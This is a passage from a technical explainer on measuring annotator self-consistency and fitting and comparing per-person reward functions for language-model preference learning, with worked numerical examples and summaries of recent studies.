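The inconsistency ratio is computed from ratings of different prompts on one theme, not from repeated questions, so someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones gets a high ratio, while someone who rates everything in the theme at 95 gets a low one. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some labels that were close to even. In the appendix's simulation, keeping only the consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Consistent annotators also aren't necessarily right about what is harmful.

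A consistent bias in inattentive choices causes particular trouble when an analyst fits one reward function per person. If two annotators have the same tastes but one picks the longer response whenever their attention lapses, that person's fitted function will put more weight on length. Because the habit recurs on a retest, the analyst will count it as lasting disagreement between the two annotators.

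### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, so clearer tasks and better screening wouldn't eliminate it. The inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and it varies with wording and type of content. Screening by background wouldn't help much either, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio. The argument is reasonable, but attention checks catch only people who have stopped reading altogether, and the researchers themselves attribute the 47 for a repeated prompt to careless reading.

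The other main objection is that statisticians already have the tools, since a Bradley-Terry model can include a separate noise level for each annotator and extra terms for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that a single noise model fails to separate two kinds of answers that need different treatment, those that contain no information and those that are informative under one particular wording. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that are biased in one direction.

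An analyst could add a term for each annotator's bias towards long responses. But if each annotator answers each question only once, the analyst can't distinguish that bias from a real preference for length. The more complex model therefore needs additional data, such as answers to repeated questions and to the same question in several wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

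### Asking again about AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a deliberate retest. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

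The annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was slight. After seeing this, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 68% rate is about 57 to 79%, and it would be wider if we accounted for the answers coming from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap in this direction. The rates are somewhat lower than a forced choice would give, because a second answer of "about the same" counts as a change.

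In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models, rate each conversation out of 100 and then rank all four models in the same session. The top-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ratings and rankings was 0.57, which means that they put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order if ties were rare. Participants had no time to forget or change their minds between the two tasks, so the remaining 22% comes from the change of format and from inconsistency.

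The same participants saw the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, nearly half of them edited their descriptions when offered the chance, and it is easy to agree with one's own general statement. Still, people can hold steady general views about AI behaviour while being unsure which of two particular answers they prefer.

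People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then asked again after a delay with the order reversed. The annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

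### Asking again about moral choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran larger retests on moral questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. Among the 52 people analysed in the larger of two studies, stability was about 99% or higher on three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on three contested ones.

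Stability here means the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%, and it is higher than the rate at which two answers match. Someone who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, stability is 80% but repeat agreement is 68%. If we account for how much participants varied, stability on the contested pairs corresponds to a repeat agreement of about 80%.

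The response times give little support to inattention as the cause of the inconsistency. On all three contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. People also answered less consistently when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model implies.

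Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of possible pairs, while models of different people did so for 73.4%. For a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error, the session models still matched only 88.6% of the time, because sixty choices are too few to identify the rules of even a perfectly consistent person. The 6-point gap between same-person and different-person agreement probably understates how much people differ, because the different-person models were fitted to data from all sessions and so had less estimation error.

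*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6 to 20% of their answers to a repeated pair, depending on the pair. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

Some of this instability may come from people changing their minds. Over the sessions, some participants began to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

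### The range to expect

| Retest | Task | Time between answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choice between two AI responses | Three days | 68% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Rating, then ranking, four AI conversations | Same session | About 78% of pairs in the same order |
| Boerstler and colleagues, contested pairs | Choice between two patients | Up to two weeks | About 80% |
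| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | Choice between two patients | Up to two weeks | 98 to 99% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Choice between two patients | Up to two weeks | Roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the pair |

For contested comparisons of AI responses, 60 to 80% is a reasonable estimate of how often annotators agree with themselves. Agreement can approach 100% when one option is clearly better, although the best evidence for this involves kidney patients rather than AI responses. A single figure for human self-consistency is therefore of little use without a description of the questions.

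This range is wide enough to change the amount of lasting disagreement substantially. In the earlier example, where two people disagree 42% of the time, lasting disagreement falls from 0.44 to 0.20 if self-consistency is 68% instead of 80%. Self-consistency also limits how well any model can predict a person. If someone repeats 68% of their choices, and the two answers are independent, even a perfect model would predict at most 80% of their choices.

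### Running a small retest

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, and also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. A study can meet both recommendations only if each person judges about 200 to 400 items. Someone who judges 100 comparisons would need to repeat 15 to 20% of them to reach the recommended number. They also recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably with the repeat in a different session. For a more thorough check, they suggest a delay of one to two weeks.

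Twenty repeats per annotator are enough to flag someone who may be answering at random, but not to rank annotators by consistency. If an annotator's true self-agreement rate is 75%, the estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 50 such annotators, the standard error of the average falls to about 2 points, even if their true rates vary by about 10 points.

A reasonable small retest would therefore have 50 annotators judge 100 comparisons each, then bring back 20 of those comparisons a week or two later. The following details make the result easier to use:

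- Keep the wording and answer format the same, so that a change of format doesn't pass for a change of mind.
- Record the strength of each preference, and report agreement separately for strong and slight ones.
- Include a few pairs in which one response is plainly worse. Disagreement on these gives a rough measure of carelessness.
- Report how often two answers match, not just how often people made their usual choice, and state how ties count.
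- Compare the first-round answers of people who returned with those of people who didn't. Only 404 of the 1,410 people in the larger kidney study gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and those who stay may be more careful than those who leave.
- Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole annotators, since twenty answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of twenty people.

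## Fitting a reward function for each person

A hundred comparisons from one annotator leave most of the 4,096 weights on a typical embedding undetermined. Every method of fitting per-person reward functions has to set those weights using either a default such as zero or information from other annotators. Methods that use more information from other annotators need fewer comparisons from each person, but their results depend more on assumptions about how people differ.

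In the formulas below, Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus the embedding of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. For a linear reward with weights w, the probability of a recorded choice is σ(w · Δ).

### A separate model for each person

The simplest method uses only the person's own choices. The analyst finds the weights w_h that maximise

Σ log σ(w_h · Δ) − λ‖w_h‖²

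where the sum runs over person h's comparisons, ‖w_h‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the weights finite by pulling them towards zero, which means indifference between all responses. This method makes no assumption about how one person's tastes relate to another's.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, fine-tuned a whole language model for each person instead of fitting weights on a fixed embedding. This takes a lot of data. For one of their three datasets, they used the five most prolific annotators of a collection of Reddit summaries, who together had made about 179,000 comparisons. Training separate models was the second most accurate method they tested, after one that also learned from other people.

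Separate models had an advantage for people with unusual preferences. In another dataset, one simulated person agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. A separate model captured this person's preferences, while the method that learned from everyone captured them only partly. This matters for measuring how far apart people are, because the people furthest from the average contribute most to the spread.

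### One model that knows who is answering

A single model can also serve everyone if it receives the person's identity as an input. The reward becomes r(x, A, h), where h identifies the person. The easiest way to supply h is to put an ID at the start of the prompt, and the model then has to learn from each person's choices what their ID implies. Dong and colleagues found that this failed on a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and that more training data didn't help.

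Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each person a learned vector instead:

e_h = e₀ + o_h

Here e₀ is common to everyone and o_h is person h's offset. The vector can act as the weights on the embedding, which gives the reward (e₀ + o_h) · φ(x, A). It can also act as an extra token that the language model reads before the text, which is the version they tested. They train the model to maximise the average over all comparisons of

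α log P(choice, using e_h) + (1 − α) log P(choice, using e₀)

The second term trains the common vector e₀ to predict everyone's choices without using the annotators' identities. Without this term, predictions would depend only on the sum e₀ + o_h, so the analyst could add any vector to e₀ and subtract it from every offset without changing any prediction. The term therefore gives e₀ a meaning of its own. It also seems to limit overfitting. With ten annotators and 23,292 comparisons, the personal model beat a pooled one when the two terms had equal weight, but did worse than the pooled one when Li and colleagues dropped the second term.

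This method assumes that each person's vector is offset from a common centre, e₀, in any direction. Each offset has as many entries as a token embedding, so estimating one well takes many comparisons; these ten annotators averaged more than 2,000 each. Someone who wasn't in the training data gets e₀. When the vector acts as an extra token, it passes through the whole network, so two vectors that are far apart may still produce nearly the same scores. In that case, an analyst should compare the scores rather than the vectors.

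### Clusters of similar people

If people come in a few types, the analyst can fit one reward function per type and assign each person to a type:

r_h(x, A) = r_c(h)(x, A)

where c(h) is person h's type. The types need plenty of comparisons in total, but each person only needs enough to reveal their type. Suppose there are two types, and on each question one type picks A with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. Nine comparisons are enough to put about 93% of people in the right type.

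The assumption is strong because two people of the same type get identical functions, so the estimated distance between them is zero whatever their real differences. Distances between people of different types can take only a few values. Li and colleagues relax the assumption by letting each person's vector be a weighted combination of K cluster vectors, with K = 5 in their tests. Dong and colleagues tried a cruder method, which gives a new person the model of the existing person with the most similar choices. It was only slightly more accurate than a pooled model.

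A related method, PAL, represents each person by an ideal point, which is a mixture of a few prototype points. According to *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), one version of PAL scores a response by its squared distance from that point in a learned space. This version can represent a preference for medium-length answers over very short or very long ones. A linear reward can do this only if one of its features already measures closeness to a medium length.

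### Shared features with personal weights

Most recent methods let people vary continuously, but only along a small number of shared dimensions. The reward is the embedding times a basis times the personal weights:

r_h(x, A) = φ(x, A)ᵀ V w_h

V is a table with one row for each entry of the embedding and one column for each of the K shared features. Multiplying the embedding by V gives the response's K feature scores, and w_h contains the weights that person h puts on them. With 4,096 entries and eight features, V contains 32,768 numbers, but everyone's choices help determine them, and each new person adds only eight weights.

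This assumes a few dimensions capture most of the ways people differ. Any taste the K features miss will look like noise.

To learn the features, Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs K feature scores, and train the network together with a table of each person's weights. Once the features are frozen, fitting a new person's reward function is an ordinary logistic regression with K weights.

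They warn that if the network is too flexible and K is too large, the result may amount to a separate model for each annotator. The features also need to be learned from data that records who made each choice. In a test with simulated people, they fitted personal weights to a pooled model's 1,024 internal features. With ten comparisons per person, this predicted 62.9% of held-out choices, about the same as the pooled model without personal weights (62.6%). Features learned together with personal weights reached 70.5%. Information about qualities that some people like and others dislike equally does little to help a model predict the average person, so training a pooled model may not preserve it.

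The same test shows how quickly personal weights improve. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length. The model learned 32 features without access to those properties.

| Comparisons from the new person | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The simulated people never made mistakes, so real annotators would need more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

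Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, starts from a pretrained reward model's embeddings. In the version they tested, V is the only shared part learned. They fit V and the personal weights together, and for a new person they keep V fixed and fit only the weights. They average the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone with ten comparisons influences V as much as someone with a thousand. Each person's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

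Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same formula but drop the restriction on signs and split the weights in two:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

The population part w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_h is person h's deviation from it. They choose V, w̄ and all the deviations together to minimise

−(average log σ(Δᵀ V w_h)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (average over people of ‖V δ_h‖²)

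The first penalty limits the size of the shared reward, and the second limits how far people can depart from it. The first average runs over all comparisons, so people who answered more have more influence. The fitting steps are as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings once, and hold out whole conversation turns for validation and testing.
2. Scale the starting values of V so that the initial reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096 entries, they could otherwise be so large that σ is almost flat and the fit barely moves.
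3. Fit everything together, and stop when the result on the validation data no longer improves.
4. Choose the learning rate and the two penalties on the validation data. Start every run from the same values, because random starting values changed validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the choice of penalties changed it by about 0.1.
5. Set every δ_h to zero and test again. The difference in accuracy is what the personal part contributes.

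For somebody new, Eldagla and colleagues freeze V and w̄ and estimate only the deviation.

*One Adapts to Any*, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), replaces the penalty with a learned starting point. Everybody's weights begin at the same w₀ and move a few steps in the direction that makes the person's choices more probable. After a single comparison, one step moves the weights by

step size × (1 − predicted probability of the choice) × difference in feature scores

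so a surprising choice moves them more than an expected one. The researchers then check how well the adapted weights predict the person's other choices, and adjust both w₀ and the shared features to improve those predictions. They give extra weight to people whose choices are hard to predict. Since nobody gets more than a few steps, nobody ends up very far from w₀.

### Why the sign of the weights matters

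Suppose there is a single feature, warmth, and response A scores 2 units higher on it than response B. An annotator with a weight of 1 chooses A with probability 0.88, and one with a weight of −1 chooses it with probability 0.12. If weights can't be negative, the closest the model can get to the second annotator is a weight of 0, which means indifference. LoRe also requires each person's weights to sum to 1, so with one column everybody has a weight of 1 and the model becomes a pooled one.

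Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe and their own method on 60 synthetic people who had opposing tastes and judged the same pool of responses. For 37% of the distinct pairs of responses, at least two people disagreed about which was better. With one column, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices and their method predicted 89%. With two columns, LoRe also reached 89%, because the second column can point in the opposite direction to the first.

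The strong performance of a single column suggests that the synthetic people differed mostly along one dimension, even though the researchers built them from ten concepts. The researchers also left out pairs on which a person was nearly indifferent. Real people's tastes are probably harder to summarise.

In general, K + 1 non-negative columns can reproduce whatever K signed columns can, so the restriction matters most when K is small. But it always limits the spread between people, because each person's reward function is a weighted average of the basis functions, and so no two people can be further apart than the two most distant basis functions.

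### Why a single basis column has no meaning

It is tempting to look at the columns of V and give them names such as "formality" or "caution". With signed weights, this is a mistake, because many different bases describe exactly the same people. For any invertible K-by-K table R, replacing V with VR and every w_h with R⁻¹w_h leaves all the rewards unchanged:

(VR)(R⁻¹w_h) = V w_h

The two annotators from the earlier example have weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) on detail and brevity. If the analyst replaces these features with "detail plus brevity" and "detail minus brevity", the weights become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.25). Each annotator's reward for every response stays the same, but the distance between their weights falls from 0.71 to 0.50. With the original features, the annotators seem to want the same things in different proportions, while with the new ones they seem to agree about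 one feature and have opposite tastes on the other. If the analyst also divides the second new feature by 10, its weights grow tenfold and the distance becomes 5.

The fitting procedure can produce any of these versions, so the distance between two people's personal weights has no fixed meaning. It is better to compare the reward functions themselves. Eldagla and colleagues penalise V δ_h instead of δ_h so that the penalty doesn't depend on which version the procedure finds. If named dimensions would be useful, the analyst can compute V δ_h for everyone and look for the main directions in which those vectors vary.

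Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 rules out many alternative sets of basis functions, but not always all. If everyone's reward function lies well inside the range the basis functions span, a more extreme set will describe the same people equally well.

Comparing even the combined vectors V w_h can mislead when the embedding has thousands of entries. Eldagla and colleagues randomly divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the scores the two directions gave to held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The vectors differed mainly in ways that hardly affect the scores of actual responses, so comparing the scores that two functions give to the same responses is safer.

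### A latent variable inferred from a few choices

The methods so far run an optimisation for each new person. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a second network, called an encoder, to do this work in one pass. The encoder reads some of a person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z_h. The reward is then

r_h(x, A) = R(φ(x, A), z_h), with z_h drawn from Q(person h's comparisons)

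where R is the reward network and Q is the encoder. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions that stray far from a standard normal one. The encoder needs many people to learn from, but only a few comparisons from each new person. In Barreto and colleagues' account of the original experiments, it read between two and eight. The method assumes that new people vary in the same ways as those in the training data, but R doesn't have to be linear.

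When each person provides little data, the penalty can lead the encoder to give everyone almost the same distribution, and R's output then stops depending on z_h. This is called posterior collapse. It erases individual differences, and an analyst could easily mistake it for agreement among annotators. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's hidden vectors barely changed as people supplied more comparisons.

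Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with shared features. Their encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over where the person stands, and combines the distributions by giving more weight to the more certain ones:

variance = 1 / Σ(1/variance_i) and mean = variance × Σ(mean_i / variance_i)

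If one comparison gives an estimated position of 1 with variance 1, and another gives 4 with variance 2, the combined position is 2 with variance 0.67. The model then compares this distribution with K shared distributions and gives the most weight to the features whose distributions are closest. The weights are again non-negative and sum to 1.

The combined variance is a limited measure of uncertainty for each person because it doesn't depend on whether their comparisons agree. If the second comparison had suggested 40 instead of 4, the variance would still be 0.67. Someone who keeps contradicting themselves can therefore look as certain as someone who is perfectly consistent, so the variance can't replace a retest.

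### Adapting in context

Finally, a model can take a person's past choices as input and predict the next one without estimating any parameters for that person. Nearly everything it uses to make the prediction comes from its earlier training.

The simplest method puts a person's past choices in a language model's prompt. Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the three most relevant past comparisons, and its predictions were close to random guessing. Barreto and colleagues gave ten comparisons to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and also got results near chance, although their simulated people had arbitrary tastes, such as a liking for adverbs. Newer models may make better use of the same information. An analyst who uses this method should check the predictions for cycles, because a prompted model's predictions may not be consistent with any scoring of the responses.

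Group preference optimisation (GPO) can do better by training a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's choices from the embeddings of their earlier comparisons. Dong and colleagues tested it on simulated people who were not in its training data and found that, with 30 to 300 comparisons, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on far more data. However, it failed to learn individual tastes on the synthetic dataset with opposing preferences.

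*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), works out what a very simple transformer does with a person's choices. It averages Δ over the person's comparisons, and with Δ̄ for that average, predicts

P(A over B) = σ( Δ̄ᵀ U (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)) )

where U is a table of numbers that it learned in training and uses for everyone. The three researchers prove that for some people these predictions stay wrong even with unlimited comparisons.

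For example, suppose length is the only feature and the responses in every pair differ by one unit of it. Somebody with a weight of 1 on length picks the longer response 73% of the time, so their Δ̄ is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Somebody with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time, so their Δ̄ is 0.96. The second person's weight is four times as large, but their Δ̄ is only about twice as large. If U is 2.16, which is right for the first person, the model gives the second a weight of about 2.1 instead of 4 and predicts that they pick the longer response only 89% of the time. The model therefore underestimates strong preferences, which shrinks the estimated spread between people.

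The researchers prove that a single simplified transformer layer cannot adapt to new people from binary choices alone, but they go too far in concluding that this is impossible even for expressive transformers. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the right weight from enough choices. Their remedy of adding the time a person took to answer is still worth considering, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and an annotation interface can record this with almost no extra effort.

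### How the method changes the spread

Separate fits exaggerate the differences between people, and methods that pull everyone towards an average understate them. Suppose people differ in one weight, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If each person makes 25 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit, the standard error of each estimated weight is about 0.4. The variance of the separate estimates is the true variance plus the error variance:

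0.3² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

Their standard deviation is therefore 0.5, when the truth is 0.3.

To predict each person's choices better, the analyst can multiply every estimate by the share of the variance that is real, which is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. This adjustment, called shrinkage, reduces the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.058. But the shrunken estimates vary less than people do. Their standard deviation is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, while the true standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.3.

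| Comparisons per person | Spread of separate fits | Spread after shrinkage | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The table assumes the ideal amount of shrinkage. In practice, an analyst usually chooses the penalty that gives the best held-out accuracy, which can be a very strong one if personal differences add little to the predictions. The fitted deviations will then be close to zero, but this doesn't show that people have the same tastes. Eldagla and colleagues guarded against this problem by repeating their fit with λ_δ at nine values from 0 to 16. The personal part didn't improve predictions at any of them, so the strength of the penalty doesn't explain why their method found no benefit.

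Separate fits get worse as the number of features grows, because each feature adds its own error. If two people have identical tastes and each person's weights on eight independent features are estimated with a standard error of 0.4, their fitted weights will typically be about 1.6 apart.

Shrinkage also pulls the estimate for someone with ten comparisons closer to the average than the estimate for someone with four hundred, even if their tastes are equally unusual. In a dataset where some annotators made far more comparisons than others, those annotators may therefore look the most distinctive.

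An analyst who only needs the spread can avoid both biases by estimating it directly. This approach treats people's weights as draws from a normal distribution and finds the variance that makes all the choices most probable, without first fitting each person's weight. The mixed logit models that economists use for consumer choice work this way. The estimate still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and it doesn't provide a reward function for any particular person.

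### Choosing by the number of comparisons

| Comparisons per person | Reasonable method | What to expect of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | One function for everybody, or two or three types | Individual distances mostly reflect the method's assumptions |
| 10 to 50 | A few shared features, with a penalised deviation for each person | Too small |
| 50 to 500 | Shared features, with their number chosen by held-out accuracy | Somewhat too small, but separate fits on the same features give a useful comparison |
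| Several thousand or more | A learned vector or a separate model for each person | Slightly too large for separate models |

The boundaries are approximate because the number of comparisons needed depends on how strong and how simple the differences between people are. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM's embeddings, 15 comparisons per person were enough to predict 83% of held-out choices. On real choices from Community Alignment, fitting a deviation to five comparisons from a new person made predictions about one percentage point worse than using the population part alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

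Shared features with signed weights and a penalised deviation would be a sensible choice for the retest suggested earlier, in which 50 annotators judge 100 comparisons each. Fifty people aren't many for learning the basis V, so it would be better to learn it from a larger dataset that records who chose what, and to keep it fixed for the retest. The analyst can fit each person's weights with and without the penalty. If the assumptions behind the example above roughly hold, the true spread lies between the two results.

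Before comparing annotators' reward functions, it also helps to randomly drop surplus comparisons so that everyone has the same number. This makes the estimates for prolific annotators somewhat less precise, but it prevents differences in the amount of data from looking like differences in taste.

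## Choosing a distance between two reward functions

After fitting a reward function to each annotator, an analyst needs to measure the distance between any two of these functions. The obvious formula can give a larger distance for two annotators who agree about everything than for two who don't.

Suppose three annotators' rewards depend on two features of a response, detail and warmth, with weights A = (2, 1), B = (4, 2) and C = (2, −1). A and B like both features and trade one against the other at the same rate, so they rank any set of responses alike. C likes detail as much as A does but dislikes warmth. The Euclidean distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

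A to B: √(2² + 1²) = 2.24

A to C: √(0² + 2²) = 2.00

By this measure, A is closer to C than to B. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can also be close together but produce opposite preferences. For example, people with weights of (0.02, 0.01) and (−0.02, −0.01) are only 0.045 apart, yet they rank every pair of responses in opposite orders.

### What to ignore and what to track

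A distance between reward functions should ignore any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, because the constant doesn't affect any choice. Two different functions can then be at distance zero. Such a measure is a pseudometric if it otherwise behaves like an ordinary distance, meaning that it is the same in both directions and the distance between two functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

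Whether to ignore scale depends on the question. Suppose one response is half a unit more detailed than another and equally warm. The reward difference is 1 for A and 2 for B, so they choose the more detailed response with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. If they answer independently, they will disagree 32% of the time, even though they rank the two responses alike. An analyst who wants to predict individual answers needs to keep the scale. An analyst who wants to know whether the same responses would suit both people can mostly ignore it. Scale still matters a little in training, because developers usually penalise an assistant for moving away from its starting point, and a larger reward outweighs more of that penalty.

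The distance should also track how differently an assistant would behave if developers trained it on one person's function instead of another's. Training an assistant on each function and comparing the results is expensive, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that it can mislead, because training can fail even when the reward function is right, and because assistants can behave alike even when their reward functions differ. For example, if two people share a favourite among three responses but rank the other two in opposite orders, both assistants will give the favourite. If the favourite becomes unavailable, each assistant will give the response the other person likes least. Measuring the distance directly from the functions avoids both problems.

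### From the angle between weights to the correlation of scores

The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors ignores their lengths. For A and C it is

(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6

which corresponds to an angle of 53°. For A and B it is 1, an angle of zero.

But the angle, like the distance between weights, depends on the units of the features. If the analyst measures warmth in units five times as large, the weights become (2, 5) for A and (2, −5) for C. The cosine is then −0.72 and the angle 136°, although no reward has changed.

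Comparing the scores themselves avoids this dependence. The analyst scores the same responses with both functions, subtracts each person's average score for the prompt, and calculates the correlation ρ between the results. For linear rewards,

ρ = w_A · Σw_C / √( (w_A · Σw_A)(w_C · Σw_C) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features among responses to the same prompt. If detail and warmth vary independently and by the same amount, ρ equals the original cosine of 0.6. If warmth has only a fifth of detail's standard deviation, ρ is (4 − 0.04)/(4 + 0.04), or 0.98. A and C then agree about nearly everything, because the responses hardly differ in the feature they disagree about. Both values are correct for their own set of responses, so the choice of candidate responses is part of the definition of the distance.

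Subtracting each prompt's average is essential. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and 10 is added to both people's rewards for every response to one of them. Neither person's choices change, but the correlation between their raw scores rises from 0.6 to 0.93. Adding 10 to A's rewards for that prompt and subtracting 10 from C's changes the correlation to −0.73 instead. Gleave and colleagues prove that in tasks with varied starting points, such constants can push the distance between raw scores to any value.

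In practice, comparing weights can give a very different result from comparing scores. For the two halves of annotators described earlier, Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine of 0.372 between the weights but a correlation of 0.92 between the scores. A correlation of 0.92 implies that the two halves order about 12% of pairs differently, whereas a correlation of 0.372 would imply about 38%. The halves were even closer in predictive accuracy, with one half's direction predicting 67.0% of the other half's held-out choices and that other half's own direction predicting 67.2%.

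Two reward functions are interchangeable only if their scores are highly correlated. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one population direction to PRISM and another to Community Alignment. The two directions had a cosine of 0.033 and a score correlation of 0.61. The PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of held-out choices in Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for the direction fitted to that dataset.

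Comparing scores also works when two functions have no weights in common. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models differ in size and architecture, so we can't calculate an angle between them. Comparing their rankings of the answers still revealed substantial differences, even between models from the same developer.

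### Rank correlation and pairs ordered differently

The share of pairs that two people order differently is the easiest measure to explain. An analyst takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts how often one function scores the first response higher while the other function scores it lower. If the differences in features follow a normal distribution, this share depends only on the correlation:

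share ordered differently = arccos(ρ) / 180°

The angle between A and C is arccos(0.6), or 53.1°, so they order 29.5% of pairs differently. If warmth varies only a fifth as much as detail, the share falls to about 6%. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is 1 minus twice this share, so it is 0.41 in the first case and 0.87 in the second.

These measures count every reversal equally, including those between responses that both people find almost equally good. They also ignore the size of the reward gaps between ranks. Suppose one person gives three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. They order every pair alike, but their rewards have a correlation of only 0.65. If an assistant gave the best and the worst response half the time each, both people would get an average reward of 5, whereas always giving the middle response would get the first person 1 and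 the second person 9.

Assistants usually generate their words partly at random, so training adjusts the probabilities of many responses. Skalse and colleagues note that two reward functions give the same preferences over all probability distributions over responses only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Two functions with a correlation of 1 meet that condition, but two that rank responses identically may not.

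A rank correlation over all responses can also be a poor measure of how well two reward functions agree on the best ones. In a list of a hundred thousand tokens, most pairs consist of two answers that no assistant would give. If users will only see good responses, the analyst should also compare the functions on good responses alone.

### The loss from optimising someone else's reward

The most practical measure is how much one person loses when a system optimises another person's reward. Suppose a system samples four responses to each prompt and shows the one with the highest score, and that detail and warmth are independent normal variables with a variance of 1. If the system uses A's function, the chosen response is on average 2.30 units better for A than a random one. A loses nothing if it uses B's function instead, but gains only 1.38 units, or 60% as much, if it uses C's.

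With normally distributed scores, the share of the gain that remains is exactly ρ, however many responses the system samples. A and C order 29.5% of pairs differently, and if those pairs mattered as much to A as the others, A would keep only 41% of the gain. A keeps 60% because reversals are more common between responses that A scores similarly. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, so an analyst should calculate the loss directly, in both directions.

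| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and C, if warmth varies a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between weights | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Angle between weights | 0° | 53° | 53° |
| Correlation of scores | 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Pairs ordered differently | 0% | 29.5% | 6% |
| Gain A keeps when a system uses the other's function | 100% | 60% | 98% |

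### EPIC

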